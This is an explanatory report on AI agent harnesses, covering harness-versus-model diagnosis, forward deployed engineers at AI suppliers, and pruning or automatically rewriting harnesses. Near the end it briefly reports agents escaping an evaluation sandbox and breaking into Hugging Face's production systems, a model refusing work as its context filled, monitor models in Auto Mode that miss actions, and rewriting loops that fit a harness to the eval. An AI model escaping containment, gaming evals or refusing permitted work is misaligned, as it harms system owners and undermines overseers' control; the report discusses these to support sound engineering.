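| Small | Large | The present harness hides the new model's advantage |
| Small | Small, and both models score near the maximum | The test or the task leaves no room for improvement |
| Small | Small, and both models often fail | The new model is no better at this work, or both harnesses lack the same thing |
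| Large | Small | The present harness suits the new model or hampers the old one |

With the grading corrected, the energy supplier's old and new models score 156 and 158 in the present harness. In a plain harness that can read the meter data, they score 166 and 190. The upgrade therefore adds 2 tasks in the present harness and 24 in the plain one. The difference of 22 tasks is 11 percentage points, plus or minus roughly 7, so the present harness is very probably reducing the gain from the new model. As with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, the result doesn't show which part of the harness is responsible, but the earlier checks on individual tasks help identify it.

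A company can bias this comparison by repairing its harness first. Chen and colleagues tested five models on 60 GAIA tasks that HarnessFix had not used for its repairs. They tried the original harness, a version repaired using GPT-5 mini's failures, and versions repaired for each model separately. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Model | Original harness | Repaired for GPT-5 mini | Repaired for this model |
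|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.3% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.9% | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 63.3% | 72.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.4% | 78.3% | 83.9% |

In the original harness, replacing GPT-5 mini with Sonnet 4.5 raised the score by 23.4 points. With the repairs made for GPT-5 mini, the same upgrade gained only 10.5 points, although both models scored higher than before. When each model had its own repairs, the upgrade gained 22.7 points. A team that fixed only the faults affecting its old model would therefore have underestimated the new one by about 12 points, or seven of the 60 tasks. The other three models show smaller differences in the same direction. It is therefore worth reading the new model's failures too, preferably before deciding that the model isn't worth its price.

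### How far to trust the labels

Many failures have more than one cause. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent had to request a payment through Venmo. The documentation in its context listed the recipient's email address as a required field, but the model left it out. The harness caught the error, reported the step as successful, and let the agent finish even though no payment request existed. An engineer could call this a model error, because the model ignored the documentation, or a tool error, because the harness hid the failure. HarnessFix assigns every failure to some part of the harness and has no category for the model. That is reasonable for a system built only to repair harnesses, but a team using its categories could not identify the model as the bottleneck.

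Either of two repairs might have fixed the Venmo task. A more careful model would have included the email address, and a clear error message would have given this model a chance to correct its mistake. The energy supplier's five tasks that kept failing needed both the meter readings and better reasoning. If engineers had tested the new model alone and then the readings alone, they would have seen no gain on those tasks either time. One label per failure can't distinguish these situations, so it is safer to record which repairs would be enough by themselves and which work only together.

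A fault can also come from how the model and the harness interact. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that when newer Claude models misused the Pi harness's edit tool, the edit was usually correct, but the request included invented fields, so Pi rejected it. The model made the mistake, but a more tolerant tool would have prevented the failure. Heule and Katz describe a model that began refusing work as its context filled up, saying the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced these refusals by changing the prompt, even though they came from the model.

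Even careful people disagree about labels. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports a review of 50 airline tasks that a team at Amazon had already reviewed separately. The two teams agreed on whether a task was faulty in 41 cases, compared with about 25 expected by chance. One team flagged 25 tasks as faulty and the other flagged 24, but only 20 tasks were flagged by both.

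AI models can read far more traces than people can, but their labels need checking. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faults found by hand, but it also wrongly flagged 12 sound tasks. That is accurate enough for choosing which tasks a person should review, but not for deleting tasks automatically. Naming the cause of an agent's failure seems to be harder. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1 chose the right category for only 18% of failures, and for 19% when it was given the correct solution, though newer models may do better.

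The accuracy of a diagnosis also depends on what information the trace includes. Chen and colleagues compared HarnessFix's diagnoses of 80 failed runs with labels that three people had assigned by hand. HarnessFix identified the step responsible in 55% of cases from the raw trace, and in 85% when the trace also showed where each step's information had come from, why the harness had moved on to the next step, and which part of the harness's code or prompt was involved.

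Labelling mistakes carry over into any estimate of what an upgrade is worth. If a better model could also have solved 5 of the supplier's 36 harness failures, it could solve at most 13 more tasks, adding 6.5 points instead of 4. The harness would still be the larger problem, with 31 failures. If the first count had been 20 harness failures and 16 model errors, relabelling five tasks in the same way would have made the model the larger problem.

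## Why do AI companies send engineers to their customers, and what do they do there?

A company can run all of these checks with its own staff, but many companies employ nobody who has built an AI application. AI suppliers increasingly send them an engineer who has. This person, called a forward deployed engineer, works for the supplier but spends much of the time inside the customer's organisation, building or repairing its application. Most of what these engineers build is harness. Anthropic's job description *Forward Deployed Engineer* lists deliverables that include MCP servers (programs that connect a model to a company's data or tools through an open standard), sub-agents, and skills (packaged instructions for a particular kind of work).

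### From Palantir to the AI companies

The role comes from Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and large companies. According to Orosz's *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (2025), Palantir called these engineers "Deltas" and had more of them than ordinary software engineers until 2016. They alternated between customers' teams and Palantir's own product teams, so what they learned on site could change what the company sold. For example, Palantir installed its Gotham software in hundreds of places, then used the patterns its engineers had found there to build another product, Foundry, according to *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026), an essay by the investment firm Activant Capital.

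OpenAI began copying the practice in 2025 with a group of two people. The group now has about 140, according to Colin Jarvis, who runs it (Ojstersek, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role*). OpenAI wants to keep the group fairly small because its main purpose is to gather information for the product and research teams.

In May 2026, OpenAI launched a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to serve more customers. It launched with more than $4 billion of investment and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm that has worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic and was expected to add about 150 engineers and deployment specialists (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI owns most of the new company, in partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that the company agreed in July to buy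 a second firm, Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. By August, the Deployment Company had about 200 people.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to Jarvis's group is its Applied AI team. Team member Alexander Bricken said in a talk that the team does technical work with customers and takes what it learns back to product and model research. *Anthropic for VPs of AI* (Bricken and Bayley, 2025) lists the team's main services as designing the application's architecture, building evals and improving prompts.

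Anthropic also has a separate services company, Ode, which it founded in May 2026 with Goldman Sachs and two private equity firms (investors that buy companies to improve and resell them). Ode has $1.5 billion in committed funding, according to Millward (2026) in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*, and roughly 160 senior engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In October, Anthropic and the London private equity firm Hg agreed to create a similar company for European businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Hg Form Company to Embed AI Engineers in European Enterprises* (2026). TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has announced a $1 billion organisation meant to place thousands of engineers with customers.

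### What the suppliers gain

OpenAI gives the capability overhang as its reason for sending engineers. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dresser (2026), writes in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that the company is committed to closing this gap and is a deployment company as well as a research company. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) argues more narrowly that community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems could benefit from AI systems but don't have the staff to build and run them.

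The suppliers also earn money every time the finished application calls a model. Activant estimates that an engineer costs about $400,000 a year. In its hypothetical example, the engineer's work leads a customer to buy $5 million of model use a year. At assumed profit margins of 50% to 70%, the supplier would make $2.5 million to $3.5 million, six to nine times what the engineer costs. Even a tenth of those sales would recover more than half of the engineer's cost. A supplier can therefore afford to sell engineering at little or no profit, which an independent consulting firm can't.

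These motives are compatible because a customer whose application works better will probably use it more, which earns the supplier more. But they conflict when the best advice is to use a smaller model, a competitor's model or no model at all.

### One engagement, from diagnosis to handover

OpenAI says a typical engagement starts with a diagnosis of where AI could create the most value. Managers and operating teams then help choose a few workflows, and the engineers design, build, test and deploy systems for those workflows inside the customer's organisation. A team usually has one to five engineers and stays for months or years, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report.

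Joe Beutler leads a related group at OpenAI, the solutions engineers who advise its largest customers. Beutler's *Architecting AI-Native Organizations* (2026) describes how the group analyzed its own work by listing every workflow in the job and recording how often each one came up, how long it took and where AI already helped. Such a list is mainly useful for deciding what to leave out, because no team can build everything on it at once.

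One customer in Beutler's talk, a large insurer, chose to build an agent to handle claims. Beutler says such a project needs three kinds of people: someone who knows the job to define good work and the awkward cases, an AI expert to set up the evals and the system's behaviour, and a software engineer to connect the data, user identities and monitoring. OpenAI's staff mostly act as the AI expert until the customer has its own.

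The agent then gains authority in three phases. The table shows them for the insurer and for another customer, a wealth-management firm.

| Phase | What the agent may do | Insurer | Wealth manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Read data and answer questions | Finds policy details and customer records for staff | Finds product details and account history for advisers |
| Assist | Prepare work for a person to approve | Summarises a claim, flags gaps and recommends the next step | Drafts meeting notes, follow-ups and portfolio reviews |
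| Automate | Complete standard cases alone | Handles low-risk claims and passes on the exceptions | Handles routine work and client contacts |

Many customers want to start with the last phase. T-Mobile had already automated about 60% of the customer interactions at its $3 billion call centre and wanted to raise that to 90%. OpenAI persuaded the company to build evals first and begin with a read-only agent.

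Moving an agent from one phase to the next mostly means changing its permissions, so a phase chosen for one model can limit the model that replaces it. Suppose the insurer keeps its agent in the assist phase because the old model mishandles one simple claim in 20. If a new model mishandles one in 500 but a person still approves every claim, the insurer will save little time until it changes that approval rule. The approvals provide evidence for changing the rule by showing which kinds of claim staff almost never correct.

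Much of the daily work is conversation and testing. Jarvis described a project in Japan that uses AI to move a customer's old software to newer technology. Migrating one such system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer may spend a full day asking the payments team what must still work after the move, and the next day turning the answers into tests. On other days the engineer writes migration code or builds a screen that shows the migration's progress. OpenAI tells new engineers to expect about half their time to be on site, though in Japan the share is about 80%.

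Jarvis wants the engineers to make themselves unnecessary. If a customer needs them again for the same problem, Jarvis usually takes that to mean they hadn't fully solved it. That standard is hard to meet when an application's model will change within a year, because the next model may need different prompts or tools. To test the next model without calling the engineers back, a customer needs the evals as well as a working application, and its own AI expert by then. Anthropic expects a longer relationship, and its job description for the engineers includes looking for new uses of AI throughout an engagement.

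### What an outside engineer can see

Unlike a customer's own engineers, who know one application, the supplier's engineers have seen many and can recognise a problem that another customer has already solved. Beutler learned the three phases while working with T-Mobile, and OpenAI has since applied them in several departments of the Spanish bank BBVA. Bricken and Bayley based their advice on hundreds of conversations with customers. They kept seeing teams make the mistake of building a large workflow before asking how to measure whether it works.

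Both suppliers collect such lessons systematically. Anthropic staff study how startups use Claude and report the patterns to the company's product and engineering teams. At OpenAI, a platform team works alongside the forward deployed engineers and turns parts of their projects into reusable components. A customer benefits from what the supplier learned on earlier projects, but the lessons from its own project may help later customers, including its competitors. Axios lists intellectual property among the concerns that could slow companies' use of AI.

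An engineer from the supplier may also know what the next model will do better. OpenAI says its Deployment Company can build for upcoming capabilities. Suppose a customer is about to spend two months building software that splits long contracts into parts. If the next model can read a whole contract reliably, an engineer who has tested it could advise the customer to wait. That advice could save more money than any repair to the harness, but neither supplier's announcement gives an example of it. A supplier could also promise a better model to keep a disappointed customer from leaving.

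Some failures come from the model, and the supplier's engineers can report those to the people who train it. In the Japanese project, one model kept making simple mistakes when it translated COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, into Java. Jarvis's engineers identify the type of task that fails and tell the researchers that the model needs more training examples of it. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job description for Seoul, defines success partly as giving feedback, backed by evals, that changes plans for products and models. A customer could write the same report, but would have more trouble showing that the fault also appears in other companies' code. Either way, the customer has to work around the fault until a better model arrives.

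This work still depends on knowledge of the customer's business. Jarvis likes to mix engineers who know the industry with others who don't, because newcomers are more likely to question how things are done. In Anthropic's example of a group of medical practices, the clinicians know where they lose time during a shift, so the engineers start by talking with them.

### Cases with measured results

BBVA has given the clearest figures from before and after a visit. Its risk department had spent months building an AI application to analyse credit risk. An OpenAI engineer then gave the team a new design, with a group of agents that check other agents' work. 赵 reports that Fran Martínez López, who leads the transformation of the bank's risk department, said accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%.

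The gain is too large to be random variation between runs unless the test was very small. With only 50 cases in each measurement, a rise from 60% to 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points. But López's figures don't show what caused the gain. The team may have moved to a newer model during those months, and reviewing agents were only one part of the new design. A reviewing agent cut rule violations by about a third in Huyut's simulated bank, so reviewers could plausibly explain some of BBVA's gain. BBVA is also not a neutral source, because it is an investor in the Deployment Company, according to American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI*.

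Anthropic's main example is its work with Fin, a company then called Intercom. An Applied AI engineer and Intercom's data scientists began with a two-week sprint on the hardest prompt in Intercom's support agent. They compared the existing prompt with a version written for Claude, and the results were good enough to justify about two more months of work on prompts. According to Bricken and Bayley, Claude then did better than the agent's existing model on all of Intercom's benchmarks, and Intercom switched to Claude. The new version of the agent resolved an average of 51% of customers' queries before any customisation.

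That 51% has no matching figure from before the work, so we can't tell how much the visit helped. The comparison on Intercom's benchmarks also changed both the model and the prompts. Claude may have been the better model for the job, or two months of expert attention might have improved the old model just as much.

Ode's published case measures time instead of accuracy. LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance, paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an agent that helps set up new customers. Setup used to take 120 days and now takes 90 or less, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a report in The Information. Setup time is closer to what a business cares about than a benchmark score, but studying a slow process closely may shorten it even without AI.

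There is almost no independent evidence on whether these visits work. The figures come from suppliers and from customers with an interest in reporting success, and nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar workflows to either the supplier's engineers or the customer's own staff, and give both groups the same model, time and budget. Without the second group, any improvement during a visit is credited to the visit, even if it had another cause. Suppliers also choose which projects to publicise, so the failures remain unknown.

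### The supplier's interest in the diagnosis

When an application disappoints, the supplier's engineers have a reason to blame the harness, because their employer makes the model. Anthropic advertises its forward deployed engineer jobs under Sales. Beutler told an audience of business technologists that "the bottleneck is rarely the model capability", and blamed the way companies organise work, assign responsibility and define their workflows. OpenAI's Stuart Sy has similarly blamed missing tools and context. Both may be right, but their employer would lose sales if customers blamed the model.

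The engineers' repairs can also increase the customer's bill. Agents that check other agents, as at BBVA, need additional calls to the model. These agents are probably worth paying for if they raise accuracy by 20 points, but a supplier has little incentive to look for a cheaper repair that works as well, such as a simple rule in ordinary software.

The suppliers can reply that their engineers do report faults in the models, as in the COBOL project, and that these reports help them train the next model. An engineer who hid a fault would also leave the customer with an application that doesn't work. This defence is reasonable for large faults, but it is weaker in the common case where a competitor's model would be somewhat better or much cheaper, because the supplier gains nothing by finding that out.

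A customer can check the diagnosis without judging anyone's motives by running the old model, the new model and a competitor's model in both the current harness and a plain one. The customer should keep control of the test tasks and scoring, because an engineer who chooses both the repair and the test can make almost any repair look good.

Payment by results would align the supplier's interests more closely with the customer's. Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee, and fewer than 10% pay performance bonuses, though Ode wants to raise that share. *Introducing Frontier AI Model Platforms*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, predicts that customers will soon demand to pay for results, such as resolved support requests, instead of tokens. Under such a contract, the supplier loses money if it misdiagnoses the problem, but both sides must first agree on how to measure the result.

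### Dependence on one supplier

Activant's main objection is that embedded engineers make it hard for a customer to change supplier. When a contract ends, a company can replace a small program that calls Claude, but changing supplier becomes a large project if the supplier's team has spent eighteen months putting its own code into the company's main workflows and reorganising the staff around it. Activant advises buyers to insist on software that works with any model. It has an interest in this advice, because it invests in technology companies and, in its essay, praises several that compete with the AI companies' own services.

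Even so, the experiments with unfamiliar harnesses support part of the objection. An engineer who spends months tuning prompts and tools for one model may produce an application in which every other model does worse. The customer's next comparison would then favour the current supplier, even if a competitor's model would do better with the same amount of tuning.

Owning the software helps only partly. Ode's clients keep what it builds and may even resell it without paying royalties, as LogicGate plans to do. But a harness that a company owns outright may still work well with only one family of models. Connections built on MCP should work with other suppliers' models, because MCP is an open standard that Anthropic has donated to the Linux Foundation, but prompts written to suit one model may need rewriting.

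A customer can leave, as Intercom did when it later replaced Claude with its own model in the agent's main job. But Intercom had data scientists, years of evals and enough conversations to train a model. A community bank that hired Ode because it had no AI engineers would find leaving much harder. Forrester suggests that large companies use both kinds of product: a supplier's own platform where they want to benefit quickly from its newest models, and a neutral one where the freedom to switch matters more.

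The ownership of these service companies also creates conflicts of interest. OpenAI's partners in the Deployment Company sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which are natural customers for it. An investment firm that owns part of both the customer and the supplier may profit from a sale even if the customer would have done better elsewhere. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey have also invested, so their advice to a company choosing a supplier might not be independent.

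### Does the need for engineers show that the models aren't ready?

Forrester asks why the most sophisticated software ever made "needs live humans to make it work". Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* attributes the demand for these engineers to immature deployments and agents that are hard to manage. Activant concludes that if raw capability were enough, AI companies wouldn't have to enter a customer's offices to learn how the customer works.

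All three are right that a strong model doesn't turn into a useful application by itself. But that is weak evidence about the model's ability, because engineers would have to do much of this work with any model. No model can read a database it can't access, or identify which payments a bank must never delay if nobody has written that down. Palantir needed its Deltas long before language models, and even a very able new employee needs accounts, permissions and someone to explain the job.

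Other parts of the work compensate for the models' weaknesses. An application needs fewer agents to check for mistakes if the agents doing the work rarely make them, and the insurer keeps people in the assist phase because it doesn't yet trust the agent to work alone. Beutler hopes employees will eventually be able to automate their own work using no-code tools for building agents, with evals and access controls built in.

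Suppliers would hire more engineers if each project became harder, but also if projects became easier and many more customers wanted one, so a growing number of engineers doesn't show which is happening. The suppliers have a more informative measure in their records of how many weeks of engineering a similar application takes with each new generation of models.

Some obstacles aren't technical. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argues that AI companies have the technical skill but lack access to boards and senior executives, and can't advise them in depth on changing a business. OpenAI replied that it often discusses AI strategy with boards. It has also put $150 million into a network of consulting partners, including BCG, Bain and Accenture, to help with sales and deployment. If Beutler is right that the usual bottleneck is who owns a workflow, an engineer who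 builds an excellent claims agent may still have to wait for a manager to decide who can authorize it to close claims.

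## Should a harness shrink with each new model?

Engineers often add a part to a harness because the current model does something badly. When a later model does it well, the part may waste tokens or hinder the model. Some engineers therefore want to delete most of the harness at every upgrade. Others want to keep and improve the parts that check and restrict the model. Researchers are also testing whether a model can rewrite its own harness.

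### The case for cutting

The slogan of people who favour cutting the harness is "Models will eat your scaffolding for breakfast." It means that a workaround for today's model will soon be useless, because a later model will do that work itself. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's API platform, discussed the slogan in *Engineers are becoming sorcerers*, a podcast interview from Lenny's Newsletter. The episode notes link to a post by Nicolas Bustamante titled with nearly the same words.

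In 2026, Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) for its strongest models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Thariq Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports "no measurable loss" on the company's coding evals.

Many of the deleted lines had protected users from older models' mistakes. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line, because older models' comments were often wrong. That rule was bad for users who wanted documentation and for complicated code that needed a longer note. The new prompt asks Claude to match the surrounding code, including its number of comments. Examples of how to use a tool had begun to limit newer models, which explored only solutions similar to the examples.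 The system prompt, the user's files and the user's request also sometimes contradicted each other, and the model had to work out which to follow.

In *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture*, Wu, Shihipar and Willison (2026) describe how explanations replaced some flat rules. A rule to verify every change to a web page is excessive when the user wants one word corrected. A better instruction explains that testing the server alone doesn't show what users will see, and lets the model judge whether a change needs verifying. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, said older models still receive the full prompt. The 80% figure applies only to the system prompt, so it doesn't mean a session costs 80% less.

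The claim of "no measurable loss" is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic doesn't report the scores or the smallest loss its evals could detect. In April, several weeks of testing had shown no harm from word limits that the company soon withdrew. Coding evals can also miss faults that annoy users, such as a model stopping after two of five requested parts to ask whether to continue. The team writes separate evals for such behaviour, but they don't yet cover everything.

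Some of Claude Code's prompt text, including its instructions for reviewing code and verifying work, also moved into skills, which the model can open when it needs them. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, found that a model may not open them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, never opened the skills that Claude Code listed on every turn, though they were available in 198 attempts at a task. It opened skills that appeared only when it worked on matching files 28 times in 66 attempts. Opus 5 may be much better at opening skills when it needs them. Still, a team that shortens its prompt by moving text into skills should check the traces to see whether the model opens them, because a skill that is never opened has almost the same effect as a deleted one.

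### What happens when engineers remove a part

Removing a step from the control loop is a bigger change than shortening a prompt. *Harness design for long-running application development*, by an engineer at Anthropic, describes a harness that builds a whole application from a short request. A planner agent writes a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and reports faults. With Opus 4.5, the generator worked in "sprints", one feature at a time, because the model stayed coherent only when the job was split into pieces.

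The engineer first cut the harness back radically. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints, and the new model worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features, and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The evaluator had become unnecessary for easier applications but still found faults in harder ones, such as a music program whose record button didn't record anything.

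Anthropic doesn't report a measured effect of removing the sprints. The simplified harness built the music program in about four hours for $124. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) reports that an earlier version took about six hours and $200 to build a tool for making video games. Because the two runs built different applications, the difference in cost doesn't show how much the simpler harness saved.

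Anthropic also removed context resets, which replaced a long conversation with a fresh one and a handover note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed them because it rushed to finish as its context filled up. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that this behaviour was gone in Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". Prabaker, also at Anthropic, said Opus 4.5 still rushed and the problem disappeared in Opus 4.6. Because even Anthropic's own accounts differ on which release fixed the weakness, a customer should test for it instead of relying on the release notes.

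*SHarP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed parts more systematically, switching off each part of four harnesses in turn to measure its effect on the score and on token use. The researchers then removed the least useful parts in groups and tested what was left on new tasks. On GAIA's research questions, the OpenHands harness scored 29.4% with all 27 parts, 35.0% with only three, and 14.4% with none. The true gain is probably smaller, since 35.0% was the best score among about ten versions. OpenHands is also mainly a coding harness, so its advice on pull requests was unlikely to help with these questions. PaperQA2, which specialises in answering questions from scientific papers, did best with all its parts.

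Removing part of a harness can save the agent a lot of work or create more. In one shopping task, an instruction to look for cheaper alternatives led the agent to make 52 more searches and product queries after it had found the right items. Without the instruction, it chose the same five products and used 74% fewer tokens. But when the researchers removed the tool PaperQA2 uses to submit its answer, the agent kept searching and answering until it ran out of steps.

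Gao and colleagues showed that some harnesses contain unnecessary parts, but they used only one model, so their results don't show that a newer model needs fewer. Giampieri tested an upgrade directly, using Cortex, a tool that turns a developer's repeated corrections into short instructions for Claude Code. The test project had its own conventions, such as reading the current time only through one module. On new tasks involving these conventions, one set of instructions raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by 66.7 percentage points. It raised the stronger Sonnet 5's by only 5.6 points (95% interval −2.8 to 13.9), because Sonnet 5 already followed most of the conventions. Cortex then marked two of the four instructions as removable. The study tested one set of instructions in a small artificial project, but it is the most direct evidence that instructions written for a weaker model can lose most of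 their value after an upgrade.

### What should stay

Angela Jiang, who leads Anthropic's developer platform with Katelyn Lesse, would delete some parts of a harness and put more effort into others. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Jiang compared older harnesses to walls on either side of the model that kept it moving in a straight line. Current models can follow a route described in the prompt, so companies can delete this steering code. Jiang expects two things to matter more. One is verification logic, the code that decides how to handle errors before work goes back to the model. The other is how an application divides its token budget between doing the work, advising, checking and recording lessons.

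Verification matters most in fields such as law and finance, where mistakes are expensive. For example, a legal application might look up every case the model cites and send the draft back if one doesn't exist. A better model will invent fewer cases, but the firm will still want the check, because its lawyers can't tell from the draft alone which citations are false. Jiang's view also suits Anthropic's business, since the company sells a ready-made basic harness and is developing tools for dividing the budget.

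Experiments give mixed evidence for keeping a harness's checks. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) removed parts of an agent's harness on 241 simulated science tasks. Removing the checks that block invalid or repeatedly useless actions raised the number of tasks containing those errors from 0 to 30. Sixteen more tasks ended in a fatal failure, 12 of them at an action the checks were designed to catch. The experiment ran each reduced version only once, and it counted the errors that each part targeted, which favours keeping the parts. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested two small models and found that most of the parts that enforced rules could be removed without a detectable loss, but removing tools or a file of lessons from earlier runs lowered the scores.

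Permissions and sandboxes need a different kind of test, because they exist to limit damage and may never affect an eval score. A small eval can easily miss the rare accidents they prevent. After 200 runs without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

A more capable model may also be better at getting past a weak barrier. In July 2026, agents that an AI company was evaluating escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. *Agent harness engineering: Separating model capabilities from enforcement* (Vaykhansky and Shaket, 2026) cites this incident and argues that software outside the model must enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy, even as other abilities move into the model.

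Anthropic designed its hosted agent service on the same principle. The service keeps access tokens outside the sandbox where the model's code runs. When the model needs an outside service, a separate program adds the token and makes the call. Giving agents tokens with narrow permissions would have relied on the model being unable to do much harm with them.

After an upgrade, a company can reduce the number of commands a person must approve without giving the model unlimited access. In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a second model reads each proposed action together with the conversation. It should allow the agent to send code to GitHub if the user asked for that, and block the same command if the user said not to. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, Auto Mode doesn't catch everything, so a sandbox still has to contain what it misses.

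### Can a model rewrite its own harness?

In automatic harness improvement, a model does much of the engineer's work. It runs the application on a set of tasks, reads the traces of the failures, changes a prompt, a tool or the control loop, and runs the tasks again. It keeps the change only if the score rises, and then repeats the process.

The main danger is that the loop fits the harness to the eval instead of the work. For example, it might add a line to the prompt giving the location of one test's files, which doesn't help with any other task. The loop can also keep changes that scored well only by chance. Suppose a model tries 20 changes that make no real difference, on an eval whose score varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the 20 will score 3.7 points above the true level, and the loop will keep it as an improvement. *HarnessCompass*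 (2026) names two further problems: feedback that doesn't show what is wrong with the harness, and changes to one part that interfere with another.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine models could improve a minimal harness that had only a command line and a way to submit answers. Each model had up to 20 rounds and 160 practice tasks. The researchers then tested each final harness on 448 other tasks, always using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The table shows the results for three of the nine models and for harnesses that human engineers had built for each kind of task.

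| Harness | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's version | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8's version | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B's version | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Human engineers' versions | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Search accounts for about four-fifths of Sol's overall gain of 16.6 points. Sol achieved this by building a web-search tool, which the starting harness plainly lacked, and a tool that removes clutter from web pages. Gains were small in office work, where the starting harness already did fairly well. On general tasks, Sol beat the human engineers by three points, or only two of 64 tasks. Huang and colleagues had also selected tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, so the gains on ordinary work would probably be smaller.

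An overall score can rise even when performance on one type of task falls sharply. When GLM-5.2 did the work instead of DeepSeek, Qwen3.7-Max's rewriting raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tests whether a model can keep improving a harness it has already built. The study used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score, out of 100, rises as the player finishes levels and falls if the player needs more moves than a human. Each model built a harness, saw its results on five games and revised the harness twice. The researchers tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, three times each. Running all three versions of the 27 harnesses on 25 games took 2,025 evaluations.

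After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.42 points on the five practice games but by only 2.80 points on the 20 games on which the models had received no feedback. The 95% interval for the 2.80-point rise runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so there may have been no real gain. On those 20 games, 15 of the 27 harnesses improved and 12 got worse, though some of the changes were small enough to be random variation between runs. In one of the worst cases, a revision cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99.

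The models could have left a harness unchanged but never did. Keeping whichever version scored highest on the practice games, including the original, would have raised the average gain on the other games to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68) and reduced the number of harnesses that got worse from 12 to 5. However, Lehmann and Vahdati chose this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

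Automatic rewriting seems to help most when a harness lacks something obvious. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started from a well-developed harness and found little to gain on 89 command-line tasks. When the models had no test results to guide them, rewriting changed the average score of three models from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. Letting each model make five attempts and choose its best answer gave an average of 72.3%. This comparison slightly understates the value of rewriting, because a company pays for a rewrite once but for extra attempts on every task. Rewriting did much better on ARC-AGI-3, where the model adapted the harness to a single long game as it played. This beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80%.

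Stricter rules for accepting changes may also help. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a system that makes small changes and accepts them only after checking that they don't break tasks that used to work. Scores rose on both practice tasks and new ones in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Cortex accepts an instruction only if it helps overall and makes no single task noticeably worse. Its instructions improved Haiku's results on new tasks by an average of 55 points. These results don't prove that the acceptance rules caused the improvements, because the systems also differ from the ARC-AGI-3 experiment in their tasks and starting points.

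The scores that Lehmann and Vahdati collected from other groups are also some of the best support for the slogan about scaffolding. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 in a simple harness and 100 in one that people had helped to develop. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 in a simple harness, more than in any of the harnesses it built for itself. The two simple harnesses differed, and the scores may come from different sets of games. Even so, a team using Sol would have gained a great deal from an elaborate harness, but probably would not have needed it with Astra.

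### Removing parts one at a time

The invented energy supplier now uses its new model for difficult bills and a cheaper, weaker model for simple questions, and both share one harness. Its engineers begin by listing each part of the harness and the problem they added it to solve. They set aside the parts that restrict the models, such as the limit on the credit the assistant may offer, because whoever is responsible for the risks they control should decide whether to change them.

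The engineers then look through the traces for tasks in which each remaining part could have affected the result. If a skill never reached the model, a test without it can't show whether it is useful, but random variation in the results can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Cortex once kept a useless skill because two tasks passed less often without it, although the model had never opened the skill in that test.

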